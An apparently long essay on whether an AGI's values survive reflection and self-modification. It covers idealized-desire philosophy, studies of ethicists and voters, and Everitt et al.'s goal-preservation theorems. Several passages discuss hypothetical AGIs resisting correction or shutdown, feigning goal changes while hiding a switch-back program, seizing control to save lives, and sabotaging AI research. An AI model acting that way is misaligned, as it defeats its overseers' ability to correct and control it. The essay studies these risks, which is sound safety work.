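Philosophers defined value by what better-informed people would want long before anyone thought of using the idea in a machine. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one that people who know both prefer.

Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth makes the observer impartial by definition, so he doesn't have to show that knowledge makes people impartial.

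In 1986, Peter Railton applied a similar idea to an individual's good. On his account, what is good for someone is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The phrase "want himself to want" matters because the informed self has different needs from the actual self. A woman who knew everything would not need an encyclopedia, but she might well want her ignorant self to read one.

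In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith defined reasons for action by what people would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires. Railton's account doesn't require convergence, so two perfectly informed people could want different things. Yudkowsky hopes for something like Smith's convergence but leaves the AI to find out whether it would happen.

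### Whether the ideal self has authority

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the informed-preference approach "unworkable". His main worry is that nobody could know what all of her possible lives would be like. For example, part of what an Amish woman's life is like comes from not having tried the alternatives. An advisor who sampled that life after a thousand others would remember them, so her experience of it would be different. The advisor could forget the other lives for a while, but she would later have to recall every life at once to compare them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations we idealize away help shape how we value things at all.

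Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the ideal a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives we might lead. She argues that appreciating a particular life often takes a particular character, and no single person could have all the characters required. Anyone who came close would have changed so much that it isn't clear why we should take her advice. A superintelligence might overcome some limits on memory and imagination, but its extrapolated version of a person would then resemble the person even less, making it even less clear why the person should take that version's advice.

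David Enoch asked in 2005 why people who define value by someone's desires should idealize those desires, counting what the person would want if better informed instead of what they want now. We replace a watch's old battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Enoch thinks that, in the same way, if nothing is valuable until somebody desires it, there is no obvious reason to prefer informed desires to the ones people already have.

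In his 2009 paper, Sobel replies that information lets someone respond to what an option is really like rather than to a false picture of it. In a careful test of which ice cream she likes best, a person cleans her palate between flavors, even though the answer depends entirely on her taste. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute continues.

*Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that relates these papers to coherent extrapolated volition, expresses uncertainty about whether Enoch's objection applies to Yudkowsky's proposal. Yudkowsky is ambivalent about the proposal's purpose. He says that its output would have no moral authority, which makes it sound like a practical way to avoid disaster. But he also says he can only take the answer he would give after extrapolation and "call it the right answer", which is much closer to the view that Enoch attacks.

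Sobel's ice cream test gives a decent reason to correct factual errors, but it doesn't obviously support changing what someone ultimately cares about. If there are moral truths independent of anyone's desires, reflection might improve values by discovering those truths. Otherwise, "better" has to mean better by a standard people already hold. A mind with little compassion could then improve by its own standard without becoming kinder.

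### Many idealizations, many endpoints

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long treated a version of the informed-desire view as his best guess, but in 2021 he explained why it had come to trouble him. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in enormously complex patterns. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and galaxy Joe can't explain to the present Joe what is good about them, but he insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe is wiser than he is or has become something like an alien.

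It is also hard to say which experiences count as learning. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Everyone who reads it is glad they did. A fully informed person would have read everything, including this novel, but an altruist might reasonably regard reading it as brainwashing.

Letting people choose their own method of reflection doesn't solve this, since they may be torn between methods or choose a bad one. Asking which method they would choose after reflecting already requires a method of reflection. Requiring them to approve of their method afterward rules out very little. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to make more paperclips.

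Sometimes the order of the arguments is enough to change the result. Suppose an AGI gives its sympathy a weight between 0 and 1 when it makes moral decisions, and starts at 0.5. It considers two arguments:

- **The debunking argument** holds that the AGI feels sympathy only because its programmers wanted to be safe, so it should mostly ignore the feeling. The AGI finds the reasoning worth 5 points. Against this, the idea of ignoring suffering repels it by 8 points multiplied by the weight of sympathy. If it accepts the argument, it lowers the weight to 0.1.
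- **Bennett's argument** holds that principles can be terrible, as Himmler's were, so the AGI should use its sympathy to test them. Its concern for the victims of bad principles supports this by 8 points multiplied by the weight of sympathy. Against this, the AGI counts 3 points for the loss of a simpler moral theory. If it accepts the argument, it raises the weight to 0.9.

| Order | On hearing the first argument | On hearing the other | Final weight |
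|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking, then Bennett | 5 beats 4, so it accepts | 0.8 loses to 3, so it rejects | 0.1 |
| Bennett, then debunking | 4 beats 3, so it accepts | 5 loses to 7.2, so it rejects | 0.9 |

The AGI hears the same arguments in both cases and weighs them by the same rule, but it ends up nearly indifferent in one and very compassionate in the other. Repeating the arguments won't make the two versions agree, because each will keep rejecting the argument it rejected before, so both results are reflectively stable with respect to these arguments.

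With these invented numbers, order matters only if the starting weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. An AGI that starts above that range ends up compassionate either way, and one that starts below it ends up nearly indifferent. Programmers might therefore reduce the danger by making an AGI start with plenty of sympathy, though Byrnes worries about the effects of too much.

An AGI could notice the problem and try both orders, but it would have to choose between the results. If it judged them by its current sympathy, it would be giving its starting values a special status that reflection hadn't justified. Yudkowsky's AI would treat the disagreement as a sign that the person's volition was unpredictable, and would be reluctant to act on it. That is sensible if the AI can wait, but an AGI deciding how to treat someone today has to use some weight.

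Carlsmith considers the possibility that different methods of idealizing his values mostly converge, or at least agree about what to avoid. For example, few plausible versions of him would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But he doubts that any idealized self has final authority, and treats them all as advisors he can trust or ignore. This may be a good attitude for a person deciding how to live, but an AGI that adopted it might be choosing for everyone else.

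### Evidence from ethicists, students and voters

If moral reflection reliably improved people, moral philosophers should behave unusually well. To test this, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, publishing the results in 2014. They asked about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against records of what people had done. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the issues.

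The gap between opinion and behavior was widest for meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the professors outside philosophy, and these differences could easily have been due to chance. In earlier research, Schwitzgebel found that academic libraries were missing about 50 percent more of their recent, specialized ethics books than of comparable philosophy books on other subjects.

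These comparisons can't show how studying ethics changes people, because those who go into ethics may differ from their colleagues to begin with and might have behaved worse without it. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran a better test in 2020 with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion about the ethics of eating meat, while others did the same for charitable giving. Afterward, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

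The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. When they repeated the experiment with other classes, the meat group's share fell from 51 to 42 percent. The lesson about Baby Jessica had made people less generous, but this one seems to have extended students' concern to animals. The students may still have been responding to their instructors' approval more than to the argument, and the receipts cover too short a period to show whether the change lasted.

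Greater reasoning ability doesn't always help. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary experiment on a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to work until one compares the rates of improvement, which are 75 percent with it and 84 percent without it. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that patients did better without the cream.

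Other participants got the same numbers relabeled as crime rates in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those who were worse with numbers and 45 points among those who were better. Kahan interprets this to mean that people who were good with numbers used that skill mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome. If he is right, a superhuman reasoner could be better than any human at defending what it already wanted to believe.

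That result may not hold up. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested a larger sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. But their finding also gives no reason to think that numerical ability removes the bias.

The closest thing to people "growing up farther together" may be a deliberative poll. Organizers survey a representative group, give them balanced information, let them talk to one another and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend and compared them with a control group. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to have to leave the country before applying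 to live there legally fell from 79 percent to 40 percent.

Someone who favors open immigration will call this an improvement, but Democrats also became less keen on some expensive social programs, so the weekend didn't simply make everybody more generous. The weekend also depended on trained moderators and balanced briefings, which somebody had to design. An AI simulating such a meeting would have to decide what counts as balanced, which is partly a moral question.

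Together, these studies suggest that reflection can improve conduct under the right conditions, but that people often don't act on their conclusions. The studies involve a weekend or a career of human thought, which is little compared with the reflection a superintelligence might do.

### Byrnes and Wei Dai on defining "good"

Byrnes has suggested that we may not need to know where an AGI's reflection will lead. We could give AGIs social and moral drives we are happy with, then define "good" as whatever they want after learning and reflecting. He has called this a cop-out, but compares it to leaving the future to the next generation, which people have always done without knowing what it would choose.

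This applies Byrnes's basic argument for human-like AGI to ethics. If reasoning and social instincts together can lead people to good values, they can presumably do the same for a machine. An AGI might do better than humans, because programmers could, for example, reduce its desire for status. Byrnes also grants that it might do worse, since humans are at least familiar and the programmers might not know what they were doing.

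Wei Dai disputes the comparison with children. People can risk leaving the future to the next generation because later generations have so far been able to repair its mistakes. AGI might quickly make some mistakes permanent, such as locking in one set of values. He would like AI's arrival to be a chance to improve how civilization handles such changes.

He also gives a counterexample to Byrnes's argument. Suppose that humans and AGIs both reflect for a long time and conclude that they should be selfish but cooperate with anyone powerful enough to be worth cooperating with. Both hold the same principle, but each favors itself. If the AGIs hold the power, they will cooperate with one another and have little reason to look after humans. The same process of reflection could therefore have good results for whoever is in charge and very bad results for everyone else.

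Byrnes replies that calling an agent selfish means nothing until we know what it wants, and that an agent can want friendship and compassion for their own sake. He finds it hard to believe that any amount of reflection would make him content with a universe that had neither. Dai is less confident about where reflection leads, and thinks people might eventually choose wireheading. Byrnes accepts that an AGI's warm feelings would also have to be directed at the right beings. He thinks designers would need to consider this very carefully, because the feelings might attach to other AGIs or to teddy bears.

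Their deeper disagreement is about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Dai says that if moral truths exist independently of anyone's instincts, the most important thing about an AGI is whether it can discover and act on them, and its original social drives might hardly matter. He wants either to postpone AGI until philosophers have settled the question or to find a plan that works whichever view is correct. He also doubts that anyone knows how to give a machine whatever lets humans make progress in philosophy. Byrnes doesn't see how his own plan depends on one theory being correct. He expects nobody will be able to delay AGI for long, and he defends his plan only as perhaps the least bad plausible option.

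Dai seems right that the plan makes such a bet. If "good" means whatever certain AGIs come to want, those AGIs can't be wrong about what is good, however badly things go for us. The definition is also hard to apply if they could come to want several different things. In the example with the two arguments, the same AGI comes to value either near-indifference or great compassion, depending on which argument it hears first.

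### AI that doesn't need perfect values

Another response is to avoid building an AI whose final values matter so much. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives that become catastrophic in a powerful system. Carlsmith criticizes this argument in a 2025 essay, but he accepts that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force, the result would be roughly worthless to humans. He also thinks current methods won't produce values good enough to avoid that outcome.

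Carlsmith therefore wants to avoid building what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that people could safely allow to run the galaxies without ever correcting it. Carlsmith points out that even an AI with perfect long-term values would probably take over the world, if only to put them into effect. He would rather have an AI that follows instructions and doesn't resist correction or shutdown, which is roughly what researchers mean by a "corrigible" AI. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the better target for now but expect the attempt to fail.

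Such an AI would mostly judge its actions directly, much as an honest person asks whether a statement is a lie and won't tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. Likewise, the AI would obey an instruction to shut down even though it could then obey no further instructions. Its motives could be fairly alien as long as they reliably produced safe behavior in the situations it actually faced. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition systems, which can be useful even though they misidentify some pictures that a person never would.

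People will also want AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money, and a rule against seizing power would interfere with this. An AI that won't lie might find a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith would reduce this risk by limiting the AI's opportunities as well as shaping its motives, which is more realistic for moderately capable systems than for a superintelligence. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power.

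Byrnes's social-instinct AGI is closer to a sovereign. It would care for a long time about how people's lives went and have its own ideas about how to improve them. Approval Reward might give it something like the restraint Carlsmith wants, if it came to take pride in being honest and leaving people in charge. But it could then reflect on that pride and ask why it should let humans make a disastrous mistake when taking control would save millions of lives, and its sympathy would favor taking control.

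## Gandhi's murder pill and goal preservation in a unified agent

People who reason their way out of compassion rarely foresee it. An AGI that could edit its own motives might know beforehand exactly what an edit would do, and this could protect its kindness. If it cared about people, it would have a good reason to refuse any change that would make it stop caring.

### The murder pill

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people. If someone offered him a pill that he knew would make him want to, he would probably refuse, because taking it would lead him to murder people, and he doesn't want them dead. He might enjoy being a murderer after taking the pill, but that enjoyment doesn't appeal to him when he is deciding whether to take it.

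Yudkowsky and colleagues expect most AIs to behave similarly. They describe an AI's preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a higher number the more the AI wants it. They think designers should build an AI that prefers to be friendly, because it would then want to stay that way. They advise against trying to restrain an AI with a separate conscience that works against its preferences.

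This holds only if the AI can correctly predict the results of its edits. The Arbital article *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* distinguishes wanting to keep one's preferences from managing to keep them. An agent will want to keep its preferences if it chooses actions by their consequences and understands how its code affects the world. To succeed, it must also be skilled at modifying itself, or cautious enough to avoid modifying itself until it is. An AGI that wanted to remain kind could therefore lose its kindness by mistake.

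Small risks could add up. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a million successive changes to its code. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying its concern for people, the AI would have about a 63 percent chance of losing that concern by the end.

### Omohundro's general argument

The same reasoning applies to goals much worse than Gandhi's. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His argument goes roughly like this:

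1. A goal-seeking agent does whatever it expects to serve its goals best.
2. What it does in the future will depend on the goals it has then.
3. If its goals change, its future self will usually do less to achieve its present ones.
4. When it decides whether to change, it still has its present goals and judges the results by them.
5. So it will usually refuse to change, whatever its goals are.

Omohundro calls this tendency a "drive", meaning that it appears in an advanced system unless the designers counteract it. Unlike Sympathy Reward, it doesn't have to be built in.

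The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't switched yet, it chooses the goal that would lead to more paperclips, which is clearly its current one.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality means taking the means to the goals one has. An agent that drops a goal wasn't neglecting it beforehand, and it isn't irrational to stop pursuing the goal afterward, because the agent no longer has it.

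This may be right about what counts as irrational. But keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, so an agent that compared the consequences would normally keep its goal anyway. The objection matters more for changes that nobody decides on. Most people who stop caring about something never decided to, and Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect an agent to resist a change it doesn't notice.

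### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and found that it fails for some agents. At each step in their model, the agent acts, the environment responds, and a utility function scores the history so far between 0 and 1. The agent aims for a high total, with later scores counting for less.

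Each action also includes a choice about the agent itself. In one version of the model, the agent chooses its next *policy*, the rule that determines what it does after any possible history. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, and its policy changes accordingly. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's power by letting it make practically any modification at any time.

Everitt and colleagues then compare three ways of working out the value, Q, of taking action *a* after history *h*:

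| Agent | Value of the action | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h′*) + γV(*h′*, π)] | Score the future by whatever goals I will have then. |
| Ignorant | Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*ₜ(*h′*) + γVₜ(*h′*, π)] | Score the future by my present goals, and assume I will go on acting as I do now. |
| Realistic | Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*ₜ(*h′*) + γVₜ(*h′*, πₜ₊₁)] | Score the future by my present goals, and allow for how the change will make me act. |

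Here *h′* is the history after the action and the environment's response, and E is an average over the responses the agent thinks possible. The present utility function is *u*ₜ, and the action would install *u*ₜ₊₁. The present policy is π, and the agent's next policy would be πₜ₊₁. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. V is the value of carrying on from *h′*, computed by the same rule, and Vₜ means that the present utility function also scores all the later steps.

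Suppose that an AGI cares about the people of a town, and finds an edit that would make it care only about how tidy the streets are. If it keeps its goal, it will look after the residents, which is worth 10 by its present values. If it makes the edit, it will neglect them, which is worth −5 by its present values. But streets are easy to tidy, so the result is worth 100 by its new values. (These numbers ignore the model's 0-to-1 scale.)

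| Agent | Keep the goal | Make the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10 | −5 | Refuses |
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

The realistic agent would refuse the edit even if it scored a million under the new values, because the agent doesn't care about tidy streets now. The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 100, although the two numbers come from different utility functions and so aren't comparable. The ignorant agent expects to go on looking after the residents either way, so it has no reason to make or avoid the edit and might make it by accident.

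### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. A hedonistic agent maximizes its total utility by giving itself a utility function that scores every possible history as 1. Its total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest the model allows, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. They give the example of an AI that types its chess moves and finds a bug that lets it change its own goals by typing a command. It makes itself perfectly satisfied with any game, and then only has to stop people from changing it back. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving.

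An ignorant agent provably assigns the same value to any two plans that differ only in what they do to the agent itself, so it could damage its own circuits without seeing anything wrong with the idea.

The reassuring theorem concerns realistic agents. If the agent's first policy is the best possible by its original utility function, then every policy it later adopts will, in the situations it actually reaches, choose actions that are just as good by that function. The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a policy that, after some response from the environment, would choose a worse action than its first policy would. The agent gives every response at least a small probability, so the new policy has lower expected utility than the first, and the agent wouldn't adopt it.

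Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that one of the best policies for such an agent never modifies itself, but his proof didn't rule out equally good policies that do. Everitt and colleagues show that none of the best policies makes a harmful modification. The agent doesn't need a rule against changing itself, so it can still make its code run faster.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and finds the best policy, which no real system does in a complicated world. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and predictions depend on what happens in the world, not on which modifications the agent has made. The model leaves out changes that somebody else makes to the agent. The theorem also doesn't rule out a realistic chess player hacking the program that reports who won. Everitt and colleagues call such tampering with evidence wireheading, and treat it separately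 from changing one's goals.

They admit it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the definition of a realistic agent includes foresight and loyalty to its present goals. Designers can still use the result to see which properties an agent must have. An AGI that cared about people's lives would be safe from the murder pill, but one that mostly wanted to feel satisfied with how those lives were going might not be. Byrnes has considered whether a brain-like AGI might come to want reward for its own sake, in which case it would resemble the hedonistic agent.

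### Changing goals to win trust

Even a realistic agent might change its goals if other agents could see them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses as its main example an AGI that wants only paperclips. Its programmers have begun to fear it and may turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was strong enough. So it rewrites its utility function to care equally about paperclips and what its programmers want.

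Suppose the AGI would make no paperclips if the programmers turned it off, 40 million if it really changed, and 100 million if it only pretended to change and got away with it. If the programmers would catch it and turn it off nine times out of ten, pretending yields an average of 10 million paperclips. Really changing is therefore the better choice, even for an AGI that values only paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* mentions a milder case, in which an agent makes itself want to honor contracts so that others will deal with it.

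Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who can scan minds and threatens to destroy everything the AGI values unless its goal changes. The AGI cannot satisfy him by behaving as a kinder agent would while keeping its old goal. Such cases fall outside the theorem because the world responds to the agent's goals as well as to its actions.

This could make an uncaring AGI kind. If it changed sincerely while it was weak, it would want to stay kind once it became strong, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. But its earlier self would have had a motive to hide a program that switched the old goal back on later. The paperclip AGI in the story has to search its own code for such a program.

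Trades could also make a kind AGI less kind. It would be easy to blackmail, since anyone who could threaten people could demand concessions from it. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI might make itself hate giving in to blackmail. For a caring AGI, this would mean letting some hostages die in the hope that fewer would be taken later. People sometimes defend governments' refusal to pay ransoms on similar grounds, so the change might be wise, but the AGI would have to make itself less sympathetic to the current hostages.

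The danger is greatest where many equally advanced AGIs compete to survive and can't agree to limit the competition. Miller and colleagues think these AGIs might give up almost everything they originally cared about to become more attractive allies. They compare this to a scenario one of them uses to teach game theory, in which Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's remaining food, then offers to remove the need to eat from the 70 percent of residents who mutilate themselves most. Nearly everyone ends up dead or mutilated almost to death. A single AGI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make such trades.

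An agent can come to oppose its original goal through a series of changes that each looked good by the values it had at the time. In another of their examples, the paperclip AGI allies itself with an AGI that wants thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two products equally. Then they meet a stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. After two voluntary changes, the first AGI hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

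As a remedy, Miller and colleagues suggest that when the AGI first agrees to value thumbtacks, it should also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be worse by the standard of its original goal.

### A series of small pills

Scott Alexander described a simpler slide in a 2012 post, *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will make him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He might take five pills for $5 million. But he would then be only 95 percent of the original Gandhi, and would mind murder a little less when he considered the next five. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is 5 percentage points more murderous, twenty rounds will leave no reluctance.

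Nothing here contradicts the theorem. A realistic agent would foresee that its successor would take more pills and eventually commit murders, so it would refuse the first pill. Refusing seems a pity, though, since a million dollars could do a lot of good and one pill would hardly change Gandhi.

Alexander proposes that Gandhi pick a stopping point in advance, such as 95 percent, and bind himself to it. The point is arbitrary, but it works if Gandhi can hold himself to it. Alexander calls this point a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on arbitrary but conspicuous points when they need to coordinate.

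An AGI might be better than a person at building such a fence, because it could write the limit into its own code. But it would first have to notice that it was on a slope. Suppose a medical AGI finds that it diagnoses slightly faster with its sympathy turned down by 1 percent. Faster diagnosis helps patients, so its sympathy leads it to approve the edit. The next month it faces the same choice with slightly less sympathy, and also with slightly less interest in whether this is becoming a habit. This gradual change, which the agent never chose as a whole, is called *value drift*.

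One safeguard would be to compare every proposed edit with the AGI's original values, not just its current ones. That would also prevent it from ever improving on its original values.

### Values that allow for revision

Gandhi might have reasons to take a pill that changed his values, because people have many values and one may be worth changing for the sake of another. A commenter on *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010) considers Charlie, a depressed man who doesn't want to take a pill because he doesn't want to be deluded. He might still take it if he cared enough about his family, whom his depression is hurting.

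An agent can also want its values to improve. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they also caution that "not every change is an improvement" and that most random changes would make things worse, so they suggest aiming the AI at something like humanity's extrapolated volition.

Suppose programmers give an AGI a rough set of values and plan to refine them as it learns. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may turn off its learning, because it judges the planned refinements by its current values and expects them to make things worse. To avoid this, the programmers could give it one permanent goal, such as doing what is best for people, and let it learn what that involves. The AGI could then change its mind about what is best for people without changing its goal, just as Fred could switch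 boxes and still want the diamond.

The AGI's permanent goal determines what it would protect. An AGI that cared directly about people would refuse an edit that ended its concern for them, even if a clever argument favored the edit. One that wanted to be good, whatever that turned out to mean, would protect its openness to argument. If it became convinced that goodness required detachment, it would willingly give up its compassion, and Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill would no longer apply.

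### Why an AI might not improve itself

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an AGI might not know what an upgrade would do. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that this uncertainty could make AIs reluctant to improve themselves at all. He applies the usual reasons people fear a more capable AI to an AI that is considering building one. A more capable system with different goals would be a dangerous rival, and the AI may have no reliable way to give its successor the right goals.

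An AI could try to pass on its goal by training its successor with the same reward. But an AI can learn to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

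Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paperclips and came to love bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting metal is more efficient and comes to love that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the original AI never cared about paperclips themselves and regards the result as a disaster.

An AGI with human social instincts could copy its innate drives into a successor exactly, but the successor's values would also depend on what it experienced. The AGI would therefore be about as uncertain of its successor's values as its programmers had been of the AGI's.

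An AGI could avoid some of this by making exact copies of itself, without any new training. Salib objects that an AI is likely to have goals that refer to itself. For example, if it wants to be the one bending the metal, each copy is a competitor. Sympathy should cause less trouble, because a copy that cared about the same people would be an ally. Approval Reward might cause more, since the AGI would want people to admire *it*, and a million copies would want the same admiration.

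Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing that doing so is risky, and controlling its successor's goals. Salib thinks seeing the risk is the easiest, because ordinary people can do it, and controlling a successor's goals is the hardest. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would want to pause until they could control their successors' goals, which would give people a chance to solve that problem first.

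But as Salib acknowledges, people may keep improving AIs whether or not the AIs want them to. He suggests that AIs might sabotage human research to prevent this. His argument also concerns AIs that act on their own goals, so it doesn't cover a system that has no model of its own goals and helps with AI research because people use it for that.

A caring AGI might also decide the risk was worth taking. Suppose it does 10 units of good now. After an upgrade it would do 40 if it still cared about people, and −50 if it didn't, since a powerful and indifferent AGI could do great harm. The upgrade then has a higher expected value if the AGI's concern has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving. An AGI that trusted these numbers would accept almost a one-in-three chance of becoming indifferent. It values its compassion mainly for what it does for people, so it will risk losing it if the stakes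 are high enough. The risk would be more tempting if a rival with no such scruples were about to upgrade first.

### Protected care and protected indifference

The murder pill argument gives some reason to expect social instincts to survive self-modification. An AGI that cared about people, judged the future by its present values, and understood how its own mind worked would try to preserve both its care and the drives behind it. If Byrnes is right that a learned concern fades when it no longer matches what the reward function rewards, deleting Sympathy Reward would act like a slow murder pill, and the AGI would have to know this to refuse the deletion. This is probably the best argument for Byrnes's claim that his plans would be reflectively stable if they worked at all.

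An indifferent AGI would protect its indifference just as carefully. Himmler would presumably have refused a pill that made him care about the Russian women digging his ditch, because he would have expected the pill to weaken Germany. An AGI that wanted everyone to feel bliss, with or without their consent, would refuse to start caring about consent. Goal preservation would keep whatever goals the programmers had actually put in, including their mistakes. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent with the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it, which is the opposite of how the corrigible AI that Carlsmith wants would behave.

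All of this assumes a single, fixed utility function that decides every question, which humans don't have. A man may want to help his brother in the morning and resent him by the afternoon. He may be ashamed of the resentment, or of being too soft. If someone offered him a pill that removed one of these feelings, his answer could depend on which was strongest at the time. An AGI built on human drives might be just as divided.

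## The unwilling addict and self-editing among competing drives

The man who resents his brother and is ashamed of it resembles the *unwilling addict* that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1971. The addict craves a drug and hates the craving. He tries not to take the drug but always gives in. If someone offered him a pill that removed the craving, he would take it at once, and hardly anyone would object.

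But Huck Finn might have used a similar pill to remove his sympathy for Jim, which he considered a weakness. When a mind with conflicting desires can edit itself, the result depends a lot on which desires guide the edits.

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a *first-order desire*. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Pomona College's course notes on his paper use his example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it. The unwilling addict, by contrast, wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a *second-order volition*, and thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

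*Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, compares the unwilling addict with two others. The "wanton" addict has the same craving, and perhaps desires that conflict with it, but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted, and if his craving faded he would do whatever he could to get it back. With a tool for editing desires, the unwilling addict would delete the craving and the willing addict would protect it. The wanton might do either, depending on what he felt like at the time.

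Real addicts can't just decide to stop craving. Burdman's *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction* argues that their desires are unusual because they survive things that would normally undermine a desire, not because nobody could resist them. Human compassion may be stubborn in a similar way, since people who learned about the identifiable-victim effect apparently still felt sorry for Rokia. Human care may therefore be stable partly because people can't get rid of it, and an AGI that could edit its own desires would lack that protection.

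### Whether second-order desires have authority

Watson (1975) asks in *Free Agency* what justifies our natural tendency to side with the unwilling addict's wish to be free of the drug and to regard the craving as an intruder. A second-order desire is still a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. Someone could be as indifferent about which of his second-order desires wins as the wanton is about his first-order ones. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question again.

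Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He argued that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with one of his desires, after which no further question remains. Watson thinks this is itself an arbitrary refusal to continue the series. Frankfurt later appealed to wholeheartedness, roughly the state in which no part of the person still opposes the desire. That may describe someone who has settled a conflict, but it doesn't help someone who is still divided decide which side to take. Levine points out in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will* that Frankfurt himself imagined a person whose second-order desires conflict.

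Watson thinks the important difference is between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath without thinking it would be good in any way. Her values are the principles and ends that she would defend as part of a good life when she is calm and honest with herself. On this view, the addict's wish to abstain has authority because it expresses his judgment about what is worth doing, and his desires about his own desires follow from that judgment.

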